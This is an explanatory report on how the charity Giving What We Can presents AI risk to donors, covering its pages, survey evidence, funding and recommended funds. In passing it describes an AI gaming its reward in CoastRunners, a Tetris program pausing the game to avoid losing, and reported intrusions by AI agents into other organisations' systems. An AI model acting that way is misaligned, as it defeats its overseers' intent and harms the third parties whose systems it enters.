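# How Giving What We Can explains AI risk to donors

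## What is Giving What We Can, and what has it published about AI risk?

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is a charity that encourages people to give away a significant part of their income and advises them on where the money will do the most good. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers at the University of Oxford, launched it in 2009 with Bernadette Young, then a physician in training. GWWC's best-known programme is the 10% Pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to highly effective charities for the rest of one's life. GWWC was one of the first organisations in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as they can.

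GWWC sorts the problems donors can help address into three "cause areas": global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and reducing global catastrophic risks. A global catastrophic risk is a threat that could do severe harm worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or unsafe artificial intelligence (AI). GWWC's main worry about AI is that people will build systems at least as capable as humans before they know how to make those systems do what their makers or users intend. A system that pursues something else is "misaligned". GWWC treats misaligned AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat that could permanently destroy humanity's potential, with extinction as the clearest case.

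### From poverty to existential risk

Giving What We Can (GWWC) began with a focus on poverty. In a talk that GWWC excerpted for its tenth anniversary, Ord traced the idea to a student essay on global poverty, which led Ord to decide to give away most of his lifetime earnings. *Giving What We Can*, a case study from REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes the organisation as "dedicated to the fight against poverty in the developing world".

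The pledge had the same limit at first. The post *Giving What We Can* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, collects the pledge's successive wordings from web archives. In July 2011 members promised their 10% to whichever organisations could most effectively use it "to fight poverty in developing countries". In the first half of 2014 the aim became helping people in developing countries "now and in the years to come". By early January 2015 it was to "improve the lives of others", wherever and whatever those others were.

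Under the middle version of the pledge, donors could already give to reduce existential risk, as long as preventing a global catastrophe looked like the best way to help people in poor countries, including people not yet born. GWWC's staff mentioned that some members reasoned this way in the 2014 consultation on the last change, *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*. They expected the new wording to make more difference to people who wanted to help animals.

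In the consultation, GWWC said it would continue to evaluate only global poverty charities and would not change its mission, vision or branding. One commenter strongly opposed the plan, arguing that practically all morally serious people agree that relieving desperate poverty is good, whereas animal welfare and existential risk have "much poorer common sense credentials". The commenter also argued that GWWC would lose the broad appeal that made it useful, and that effective altruists who thought poverty a distraction would slowly hollow out its mission. A staff member replied that donors to other causes would take nothing away from the work on poverty.

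In *Giving What We Can is Cause Neutral*, Hutchinson (2016) wrote on GWWC's behalf that it was not permanently committed to any one problem, but that its website and presentations typically dealt with global poverty and its recommended charities worked in global health. By 2022, its focus had widened. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022), Julian Hazell, a research associate at GWWC, listed animal welfare and "safeguarding the long-term future" among its areas.

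Giving What We Can's vision now includes existential risk. As of November 2026, its page *We're committed to transparency in all our work* gives the vision as "a world free from preventable suffering or existential risk". Its mission is to pursue that vision by making it a cultural norm to give effectively and significantly. Neither statement mentions poverty by name.

The 2014 commenter was therefore right about the scope, but members' donations have shifted much less. Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income* reports that 48% of pledge donations in 2025 went to global health and wellbeing, 14% to reducing global catastrophic risks, 12% to animal welfare and 26% to "other".

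### Size and funding

The *2025 Impact evaluation* from Giving What We Can (GWWC) reports that roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record over $80 million in donations with GWWC each year. By November 2026, 11,460 people had taken the 10% Pledge, and another 1,814 had an active Trial Pledge, which lets people start with 1% of income or more. GWWC cost its funders $2.3 million in 2025 and estimates that it caused $16 million in additional giving to highly effective charities, or about $7 for each dollar spent. The $7 figure is an average over past work, and GWWC warns against reading it as the return on the next dollar.

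GWWC charges no fees to donors or charities. As of early 2026, about half of its funding came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. About 30% came from individuals, including staff who accept a lower salary, and about 20% came from interest on donations it had not yet paid out. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the charity evaluator GiveWell helped to start it (GiveWell, 2017, last updated December 2025). GWWC discloses that Coefficient Giving also funds some of the organisations whose charity research GWWC assesses.

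Open Philanthropy made one of its grants to GWWC, $600,000 for general support, under its programme to build up the community of people working to reduce catastrophic risks. The grant most likely dates from November 2021, because Open Philanthropy's notice of a later grant, for $2,361,905, refers to support in that month. That later grant, made in February 2023, was instead part of the foundation's work on growing the effective altruism community, as was the $785,000 grant of February 2024 described in Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can General Support* (2024). In November 2024 Open Philanthropy gave another $2.2 million under a programme that helps people do good through their careers and donations.

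The catastrophic-risk grant makes up about a tenth of the $5.9 million in those four awards. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) also describes the effective-giving strand of the foundation's careers-and-donations fund as raising money for global health and development. The grant headings give little reason to suspect that GWWC writes about AI because its largest funder pays it to, although GWWC can spend general support on whatever it likes.

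### Three cause areas and three tests

The cause areas differ in whom they help and in how easily that help can be measured. Global health and wellbeing includes programmes against hunger, poverty and disease, along with education and mental health. Animal welfare covers work to reduce animal suffering and change how people produce food. The catastrophic-risk area is mostly about preventing events that have not happened, so its results are harder to measure.

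To compare problems this different, GWWC uses three tests:

- **Scale** is the size of the problem: how many it affects, and how badly.
- **Neglectedness** is how few resources the problem gets for its size. Where little money has gone so far, good projects are more likely to be still waiting for it.
- **Tractability** is how far more resources would actually help. A huge and ignored problem is a poor use of money if nobody can do anything about it.

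A cause doesn't have to do well on all three criteria for GWWC to recommend it. On *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, its main page for the area, GWWC calls reducing these risks "the least tractable of the high-priority cause areas we recommend supporting". It recommends the area anyway because the scale is enormous and there are few projects. To illustrate the neglect, GWWC cites the international body that upholds the ban on biological weapons, which had an annual budget of $1.4 million as of 2016, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. By contrast, GWWC regards many global health interventions as highly tractable.

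Much then depends on the first test, scale. If the scale of a catastrophe includes everyone who might have lived after it, even a small chance of preventing one can outweigh a sure benefit to people alive now. A donor who counts only the living would estimate a much smaller scale. GWWC concedes that these risks "are largest in scale when we think about how they could affect future generations".

### The AI material, in order of date

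Giving What We Can (GWWC) has published one long page on AI, *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, and several shorter pieces. Michael Townsend, then a researcher at the charity, wrote the long page for donors who are choosing a cause and know nothing about the subject. In *Research notes for "Beneficial artificial intelligence"*, Townsend (2021) dates the page to December 2021 and names five reviewers. It has a little over 2,000 words, plus charts. It gives some examples of AI systems going wrong, discusses scale, neglectedness and tractability in turn, describes two kinds of work that donors could fund, and ends with reasons to prefer another cause.

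Townsend drew mainly on the work of Open Philanthropy and of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Much of the thinking behind GWWC's main AI page therefore came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that provides half of GWWC's budget. The page is not an independent check on that thinking, though this does not make the thinking wrong.

Parts of the page are out of date. Its newest example of AI progress is AlphaFold, a 2020 system that predicts protein structures, and its figures for spending on AI safety stop at 2019. Someone has revised the giving options at the bottom, but Townsend's text higher up still recommends the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research centre in California. Giving What We Can says on its separate page for the centre, *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)*, that the centre is no longer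 a recommended programme, though donors can still support it.

Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, by Alana Horowitz Friedman and Townsend, is the page for the whole cause area. It introduces pandemics, AI and nuclear weapons to donors choosing between broad causes, and gives AI a single paragraph of fewer than 100 words. The page has no clear date because GWWC keeps editing it. In March 2026 it pointed donors to more than one recommended fund. By August it named only one, though its explanation of the risks had not changed.

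On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Three days later, Giving What We Can responded with its next piece, *Rapid progress in AI* (2023), a four-minute article subtitled "A call to action and what you can do". GWWC adapted it from a piece by Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that advises donors. The article is for people who had seen the headlines. It explains who signed the statement and what worries them, then suggests giving as an option for readers who are not going to change careers. It links back to the 2021 page for the fuller case.

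By 2025, GWWC was willing to open its newsletter with AI. Giving What We Can's *April news* (2025) went out on 24 April, the day before World Malaria Day and a few weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following two years, came out. The issue takes nine minutes to read, and only the opening is about AI. GWWC asks little of its subscribers, many of whom already give, and describes AI safety as "a cause area worth considering". The writer then turns to the cuts in foreign aid and says that raising AI is not meant to play down the crisis in funding for global health. These subscribers might well have joined because of malaria nets, and the writer evidently expected some of them to object.

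In 2026 GWWC turned to a different audience, viewers of Rational Animations, a YouTube channel of animated explainers. The channel had already made videos such as *AI could be a tool for global control* (2025), on how people could misuse AI and how accidents could happen. GWWC built landing pages for viewers who wanted to act on what they had watched. The version online in July, Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, accompanied a video on stable totalitarianism, meaning a repressive regime that nobody can ever remove. By September there was a version with the channel's name at the top, the same title and nearly the same text. Both are a few hundred words long, and their only purpose is to raise donations for GWWC's own fund for these risks. Both list "unsafe AI" first among four threats without explaining why AI might be dangerous, so viewers have to get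 the reasons from the video.

GWWC started its own YouTube channel that same summer, but the channel doesn't cover AI. In *The first video from Giving What We Can's new channel is out*, Portela (2026) explained that GWWC hired him to make videos after the success of *AI in Context*, a channel about AI from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. His channel would cover "everything in the EA universe that isn't AI", and its first video is about malaria. So GWWC relies on other people's channels for videos on AI, and its own fullest explanation is still the one from December 2021.

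### One cause area, several names

The catastrophic-risk page used to be called "Safeguarding the long-term future". GWWC explains in a note near the top that the new name better fits "the causes and organisations we now recommend". The note is undated, but the April 2025 newsletter already uses the new name.

The old title referred to longtermism, the moral view that improving the far future, and so the lives of people who do not exist yet, is among the most important things anyone can do now. The new title refers to a class of dangers that a donor can care about without being a longtermist, since a pandemic or an AI disaster could kill people who are alive today. However, GWWC's stated reason for the change concerns only which organisations it recommends. It has not said that it changed its mind about future people, and nothing in the text of the page suggests that it did.

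Apart from the note, the phrase about safeguarding the long-term future still appears in four places on the page. The first sentence is addressed to donors who care about "the entire trajectory of humanity", and the argument from scale still includes "everyone who could ever live". The web address of the March 2026 copy still contained "long-term-future". Townsend's AI page, which is under this one, uses the old phrase three times and presents safe AI as one of the best ways to safeguard the long-term future.

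In 2026, the site's navigation menu uses another name for the area. The menu on Giving What We Can's *Recommendations*, a page of frequently asked questions, lists it as "Existential risk", beside "Global health" and "Animal welfare", with the tagline "Protect future generations". That name is narrower than the title of the area's own page, because a catastrophe could kill millions and still leave humanity able to recover. The menu entry also brings back the emphasis on future people that the page's new title had dropped. Further down, the same menu uses "Global Catastrophic Risks" again.

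## How do the pages argue that AI risk deserves donations, and what doubts do they admit?

Giving What We Can's 2021 page starts with examples of AI that has already gone wrong. OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to finish the race quickly. The boat scored more by hitting the same targets over and over, and it never finished. Amazon built a tool to screen job applicants' CVs, hoping for a fairer process. The tool marked people down for words like "women's" and "netball", and up for words that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

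These examples are easy to follow, but they show different problems. The CoastRunners boat exploited a gap between the score and what OpenAI wanted. Amazon's tool picked up a prejudice from its data, which is bad for the applicants but has little to do with losing control of a machine. Only CoastRunners supports the page's later argument about extinction. Townsend returns to the Amazon example when discussing governance, where it fits better.

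Both examples now seem mild compared with more recent incidents. By October 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Donors who can't take the spinning boat seriously might be more concerned by these intrusions.

### Will AI become powerful enough?

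Townsend's argument from scale depends on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As signs of progress, Giving What We Can cites roughly $40 billion of disclosed investment in AI companies in 2019 and computer-generated faces that went from blurry in 2014 to photographic within a few years. Townsend warns readers not to rely on these signs, because people disagree about what counts as impressive. The remaining evidence is expert surveys, which according to the page show that most AI experts think human-level AI is more likely than not this century.

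The page's chart shows when experts expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses the same definition in its surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined forecast from 2016 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. But AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which ought to mean nearly the same thing. In all three surveys, the forecast for occupations was more than sixty years later, which puts the 50% date from the 2016 survey after 2120.

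So the claim about "this century" depends on which question one picks. Townsend concedes that some experts "provided inconsistent responses to the same question when worded differently", but doesn't tell readers that the inconsistency is big enough to reverse the claim.

Townsend also raises the fair question of why anyone should trust people in a field to judge how promising it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the same worry among the known biases of expert surveys. Lately, though, experts have underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% on one batch of those problems soon after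 the survey closed.

The page's claim is therefore safer now than when Townsend wrote it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, with 2050 as the most likely midpoint if so. The definition covers only non-physical work, which makes it easier to meet. On average, the experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would affect society at least as much as agriculture did. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters who had taken the previous year's survey gave a much earlier median date, 2030, for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task.

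### Why would powerful AI be dangerous?

Giving What We Can first argues by analogy. Humans came to dominate the planet through intelligence rather than strength, and the survival of endangered chimpanzees now depends on human choices. Human survival might one day depend on AI in the same way.

Townsend calls the chimpanzee analogy imperfect without explaining where it fails. One difference is that chimpanzees didn't build humans, whereas AI developers choose what to train, can test a system before they release it and, so far, can usually switch it off. Another is that evolution gave humans a drive to compete for land and status, which an AI needn't have. The analogy does fit the worry that misaligned AI could harm people through indifference, since people mostly threaten chimpanzees because they want the forest for something else, not because they hate them. It makes it plausible that a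 less intelligent group can lose control of its future, but gives no reason to think that AI would take control.

AI researchers seem to see a similar gap. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Most respondents (82%) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, as the boat did. The median respondent rated only one trait, taking actions to gain power, below an even chance.

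The page's other argument, which partly fills this gap, is about the "specification problem", the difficulty of stating exactly what we want an AI to do. Townsend borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a highly intelligent AI to cure cancer. It makes a drug that kills the cancer cells within hours but also kills the patients, because killing them was the simplest way to get rid of the cancer.

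Russell's cancer story is dated as an example of misunderstood instructions, because a modern chatbot can explain that nobody wants the patients dead. The harder problem arises in training, where developers reward what they can measure and a system can learn to earn the reward in ways they would never approve. CoastRunners illustrates this problem better. A reader in 2026 could easily dismiss Russell's example and think that the problem had gone away.

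Townsend adds that such disasters would be less likely if people could ask an AI how it plans to reach its goals and trust the answer, though researchers can't yet do this robustly. When Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI's choices.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers about a version of Russell's argument. It found that 58% considered the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 27% thought that working on it *today* was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 40% thought it less valuable. That comparison matters most to a donor, and GWWC doesn't mention it. Another result is more helpful to GWWC, since 69% wanted society to give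 AI safety research a higher priority.

The Giving What We Can page on the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) gives a shorter version of the argument. It says future machines may be more capable than humans and "intrinsically unpredictable by humans", so some could do irreversible harm. This version is weaker because a machine can be unpredictable without being dangerous. A good chess program, for example, is harmless even though the people it beats can't predict its moves.

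### Is the cause neglected?

Giving What We Can estimates that the world spent less than $2 million on AI safety research in 2014 and nearly $10 million in 2017. Its figure for 2019, roughly $40 million, covers grants and donations to reduce AI risks in general, so part of the increase may come from the change in what is counted.

Townsend admits that the growth matters. Work on AI risk had a smaller gap than GWWC's other priorities between the money available and the money organisations could use well. Townsend still concludes that the cause is neglected, because it gets far less money than other causes of comparable scale and organisations will be able to spend more as the field grows.

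As a donor, I'd put little weight on either reason. Almost any budget looks small beside the end of humanity, so the comparison mostly repeats the argument from scale. The point about growth is a prediction about later years, and doesn't show whether organisations were short of money in 2021. The page could have more usefully compared grants for making AI safe with private investment in AI, which was a thousand times larger by its own figures. Even that comparison would need a caveat, because AI companies also pay for some safety work themselves.

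Because funding is growing, a donor needs to know whether good projects are growing faster than the money. Townsend didn't know, but the growth in funding doesn't refute the case for giving.

### Can donations help?

Giving What We Can admits that tractability is uncertain, because the field is too new for anyone to be confident that its problems are easy or even solvable. Townsend thinks it's worth trying anyway because the problem is so large. The argument has now relied on scale to make up for weak answers on both of the other tests, so a donor who doubts the scale has little other reason to give.

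The page divides the work into a technical challenge and a political one. The technical challenge is to make powerful AI do what people want, for example by building systems whose goal is to satisfy human preferences. The political challenge is to share the wealth from AI fairly and to give companies reasons to be careful. Townsend uses an idea called "value erosion" from Allan Dafoe, then a professor at Oxford. A company that builds powerful AI keeps much of the reward if the AI is safe but shares the harm with everyone else if it is unsafe, so it has an incentive to hurry. Even an AI that works as intended could produce extreme inequality or lock in the values of a few people.

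The political argument has held up best, because employees of leading AI companies now share Dafoe's worry. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that progress.

In the research notes, Townsend was most uncertain about "whether and to what extent" more money for the two charities the page named, CHAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Nobody knew how tractable the problem was, and it was unclear whether the charities lacked money or people with the right skills who wanted to do the work. Townsend thought the page would benefit from further investigation into this.

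The main page includes the doubt about tractability, but on funding it says that "there is still room for additional funding to make a difference". GWWC deserves credit for publishing the notes and linking to them, but few donors will click through, and those who don't won't learn that the author was least sure about the funding step. Giving What We Can's *What problem is the Centre for the Governance of AI working on?* says more plainly that GWWC has no further information on GovAI's cost-effectiveness, beyond its working in a high-impact area and "taking a reasonably promising approach".

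### The doubts on the cause pages

The AI page has a section on why a donor might choose another cause. Giving What We Can mentions a "(perhaps exaggerated) history of false predictions" about AI and admits that the experts in the surveys hadn't thought much about their forecasts. It then refers doubters to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who was once sceptical about prioritising AI and changed his mind. This is a weak answer, because much of the page already relies on Open Philanthropy's work. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, says in a note on its early write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that its thinking has since changed. Townsend's page has no such note, though it does acknowledge that causes like global health have "more certain and tested solutions".

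Giving What We Can goes further on its page for the whole catastrophic-risk area, explaining that nobody can test whether a project prevented an existential catastrophe, so donors have to rely heavily on theory. It suggests that some donors might see the lack of evidence as a reason to fund more research. That makes sense for research that could answer an open question, but it doesn't help donors judge a lobbying campaign.

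GWWC also expects some readers to care less about future people than about people alive today, or to doubt that the future will be especially large or good. It disagrees with the first group but treats this as a question of values. These doubts matter less for AI than they did in 2021, because forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner. Even a 1% chance of extinction within the lifetimes of today's eight billion people would mean an expected 80 million deaths among them, without counting anyone unborn. The AI page doesn't make this argument. It also wouldn't resolve the worry about evidence, because the size of a risk doesn't show whether donations reduce it.

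### From caution to appeal

The June 2023 article, by contrast, opens with the extinction statement in full. It describes a program that was given the goal of not losing at Tetris and paused the game, then an imagined AI that turns the whole world into a paper-clip factory and removes the humans who object. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks. Hinton used to think that there were 30 to 50 years left, and now "wouldn't rule out a year or two". The article has no section on reasons to choose another cause, and the only doubt it admits is that the exact risk is uncertain.

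It also states that in a 2022 study nearly 50% of the AI researchers surveyed put the risk of AI leading to human extinction at 10% or more. The researchers answered a somewhat different question. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better than humans, and then to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which could include outcomes other than extinction, and 48% gave it at least 10%. GWWC also leaves out that the median answer was 5% and that a quarter answered zero. The survey had a 17% response rate.

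The mistake makes little difference. AI Impacts also asked smaller groups directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10% when the question was about humans failing to control AI, so at least half of that group of 162 put the probability at 10% or more. A year later, Grace and colleagues found that the 48% figure had fallen to 38%, while between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on the direct questions. A fair wording today would be "between two-fifths and half".

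Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author replied that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%. This is a good reply to the charge that worried researchers skewed the sample, but it doesn't show that the 5% is accurate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. For a donor, the surveys are good evidence that worry is common in the field, but they don't establish how large the risk is.

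GWWC's alarm in 2023 no longer looks premature, because worry among researchers has grown since then. In 2023, about 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a newer survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, though the questions differed. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

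The April 2025 newsletter was calmer, even though it opened with the *AI 2027* scenario. Giving What We Can granted that the danger can feel "distant or speculative" and told readers that donating was far from the only way to help, since direct work and lobbying were "pretty important here". It also made a new argument to donors committed to other causes: advanced AI could shape the future of everyone, including animals and people in extreme poverty. The point about lobbying still holds. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more open. Donors can fund research and advocacy on such a plan, but only governments could enforce it.

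By 2026 Giving What We Can expressed almost none of its earlier doubts. On its appeal page for viewers of Rational Animations, it says that the field is small, that "funding is one of its real constraints" and that a donation "directly grows what these grantmakers can do". It keeps one caveat, that impact is harder to measure in this field than in global health, but now presents it as a reason to trust its choice of experts.

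### Is AI safety short of money?

The sentence about funding answers the question Townsend left open in 2021, but the appeal page gives no evidence for it. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants, launched a fund for AI projects in 2026 and wrote in the announcement that "what's scarce is organizations". It thinks there are plenty of courses and fellowships for individuals, but too few organisations that can hire those people and put money to use.

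EA Funds also expects far more money soon. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, with much of the early spending going towards making the transition to advanced AI go well. That money hasn't arrived yet, but if even a small part of it does, AI safety will be hard to describe as neglected in the sense Townsend used.

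EA Funds was asking for donations, and its reasoning has some merit. New organisations usually start with small grants, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. Many large funders don't make grants that small. EA Funds' new fund started with about $1 million, and EA Funds believed it could use several times as much. Forethought, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, reported that it might want to hire more people than it could afford. *We need unhobbled donors* makes a related case for independent donors, arguing that the biggest funders are slow and tend to back a single view of what will work.

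EA Funds and Forethought were both raising money when they wrote this, so donors have reason to discount it somewhat. None of these sources gives a current total to compare with the $40 million figure for 2019. Still, there has clearly been some growth. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports more than $1 million in grants from a single fund in six months, while the whole field spent less than $2 million in 2014.

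GWWC's sentence is defensible because it describes funding as only one of the constraints. New and small projects lack money, and founders are scarce everywhere. The appeal page leaves out timing. Ransohoff argues that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether enough organisations exist when large-scale funding arrives, which would make a donation now worth more than the same donation in 2029.

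## Where do the pages send donors' money?

In 2021 Giving What We Can recommended two research centres, CHAI for donors who cared most about the technical problem and GovAI for those who cared most about the political one. Both were under five years old. It credited CHAI with funding and training nearly 30 PhD students, and GovAI with informing policymakers in the US and the European Union. But Townsend wasn't sure that more money for either would reduce the risk.

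At the time, GWWC kept a list of "trusted evaluators". GWWC uses "evaluator" to mean an organisation that assesses charities or makes grants. If a trusted evaluator backed a charity, GWWC could recommend it without having looked closely at how the evaluator reached its view.

In 2022 GWWC initiated the Longtermism Fund and asked Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, to choose the grants. Donors could already give to EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals and new projects, some of them hard to understand without knowing the field. GWWC wanted a fund for people who would rather support larger organisations with work that is easier to explain. GWWC wrote the launch announcement and the grant reports. The fund has been called the Emerging Challenges Fund since November 2023.

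### The 2023 evaluations

In 2023 GWWC started to examine the evaluators, two in each cause area. The two for catastrophic risks were the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and GWWC recommended both in November.

A "recommended program" now needed the backing of an evaluator that GWWC had examined and decided to rely on. Other charities and funds could stay on the donation platform as "supported programs" if they worked on an important problem in a reasonably promising way. CHAI and GovAI became supported programs. Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* explains that a fund run by Founders Pledge, which GWWC had previously recommended, did too. The fund was moved because GWWC hadn't yet evaluated Founders Pledge, and GWWC hadn't found fault with any of the three.

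According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can (GWWC) spent an average of only about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, equivalent to two people working for a week, and much of that time went on planning and correspondence. Townsend (2023) acknowledges other limits in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*. GWWC's researchers had no deep expertise in most of the field. They could see only some of the fund's past grants, and Longview had removed sensitive details from some of those. Experts in the field often disagree about whether a given grant does good or harm.

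GWWC also had a conflict of interest, because it had started and publicised the fund it was judging, and both belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Partway through the evaluation, GWWC handed the fund's communications over to Longview. Townsend discloses all this near the top of the report, but later counts in the fund's favour that GWWC had created it with much the same goals as GWWC's own new fund. Those shared goals are a reason to think the fund suited GWWC's donors, but they aren't evidence that its grants were good.

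The evidence on the grants was thin but encouraging. Townsend describes two of them. For the first, Longview consulted two independent advisers and the previous funder, and made some of the money depend on how the project did in its first year. Townsend found no serious gap in the reasoning, but didn't know the technical area and had to take most of the key premises on trust. The second grant was several years old and went to an organisation GWWC knew, which had since met or exceeded Longview's forecasts. This comparison, for a single grant, was the closest the report came to checking results.

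Townsend also found weaknesses. Longview made forecasts for some grants but not others, and checked them only when a grant came up for renewal. It had no fixed measure of how much good a grant would do. Longview replied that it makes few enough grants to rank them against each other, and Townsend accepted this. GWWC saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then turned down, so GWWC could say little about what Longview rejects.

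The most awkward finding was that GWWC had left the possible downsides of grants, and the case against them, out of the public reports. Longview had considered one or the other in almost every case where the researchers could see its internal reasoning. Townsend accepts most of the blame on GWWC's behalf and notes that the Long-Term Future Fund published less information but was more even-handed. It was good of GWWC to publish this about itself, but it did something similar in 2026, when it dropped most of its earlier doubts from the appeal to Rational Animations viewers.

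Giving What We Can found that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. But the fund was slow to answer applicants and recorded too little of its reasoning. Applications had grown faster than its capacity to handle them.

### Why GWWC couldn't choose between the funds

Townsend could not say whether an extra dollar would do more good at the Long-Term Future Fund or at Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview had better processes, but Townsend didn't think this meant it made better grants. The Long-Term Future Fund gave more to AI work and was more likely to fund projects nobody else would. The Emerging Challenges Fund more often replaced money from Open Philanthropy or Longview's wealthy clients, who could then spend it elsewhere.

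Donors might reasonably care about that last difference, because if a gift to a project leads a foundation to give the project less, the gift in effect funds whatever the foundation does with the money it saves. GWWC thinks this is generally good, because it expects the foundation to spend the money well, but concedes that donors whose values differ from the foundation's may disagree.

GWWC dealt with the uncertainty by dividing the money equally between the two funds "until our next evaluation", but it never re-evaluated either one. *GWWC's 2025 charity recommendations* (2025) still included both, and *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* shows that GWWC was still relying on the two 2023 reports. So for more than two years, its advice on catastrophic risks depended on roughly 20 days of research. GWWC had also hoped to evaluate the Founders Pledge fund in 2024, but hadn't done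 so by the summer of 2026.

### Why a fund and not a charity?

In November 2023 GWWC created its own fund, the Risks and Resilience Fund, which pools donations and passes them on. GWWC had found that donors often couldn't choose between several top-rated funds in the same area, so it offered them a single default. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* describes the fund's approach as "more hits-based" than in other areas, which means funding projects that will often fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly.

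GWWC generally prefers funds to single charities because funds give donors the expertise of full-time or specialist grantmakers for free. It thinks this argument is stronger for catastrophic risks, because the field changes quickly and results are hard to measure. So it doesn't recommend any individual charity in this area, although donors with time or expertise can still pick one from the platform.

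The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, paid $6,000 for a one-month review of research on how AI models learn from examples in their prompts, and $62,150 for experiments on "debate", a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems. Few donors would have heard of these projects or been able to judge them. In Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview reports that more than half of what the fund allocated in 2024 went to civil society groups that had been invited to help draft the code of practice for the EU's AI law. A pooled fund suits that kind of work well because the groups needed money quickly, and from several sources so that no single interest could seem to control them.

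The drawback was that donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund had to trust GWWC to pick a grantmaker, and the grantmaker to pick a project. Neither grantmaker worked only on AI, so donors who cared only about AI also paid for some work on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

### How much money has moved

The Risks and Resilience Fund made its first grants in early 2024. By July 2026 it had paid out about $1.45 million, £432,000 and €122,000, or a little over $2 million in total. Giving What We Can kept to the equal split. In the grants since October 2024, the two funds' totals match exactly in all three currencies.

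Longview received $325,000 in July 2025, but EA Funds didn't receive the same amount until December because it was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Most of what GWWC's donors give to this cause seems to reach it by routes other than the fund. The cause received 14% of pledge donations in 2025. If it also received 14% of the $80 million or more that donors record with GWWC each year, it would get about $11 million. The fund paid out roughly $1.3 million in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the $80 million includes donations from people who haven't taken the pledge.

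Longview depended more on the fund. About $1.1 million of the fund's money has gone to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which has granted just over $3.5 million since 2022. In 2023 Townsend wrote that GWWC might reconsider the equal split if its donations made up a large share of either fund's grantmaking.

### Both funds close

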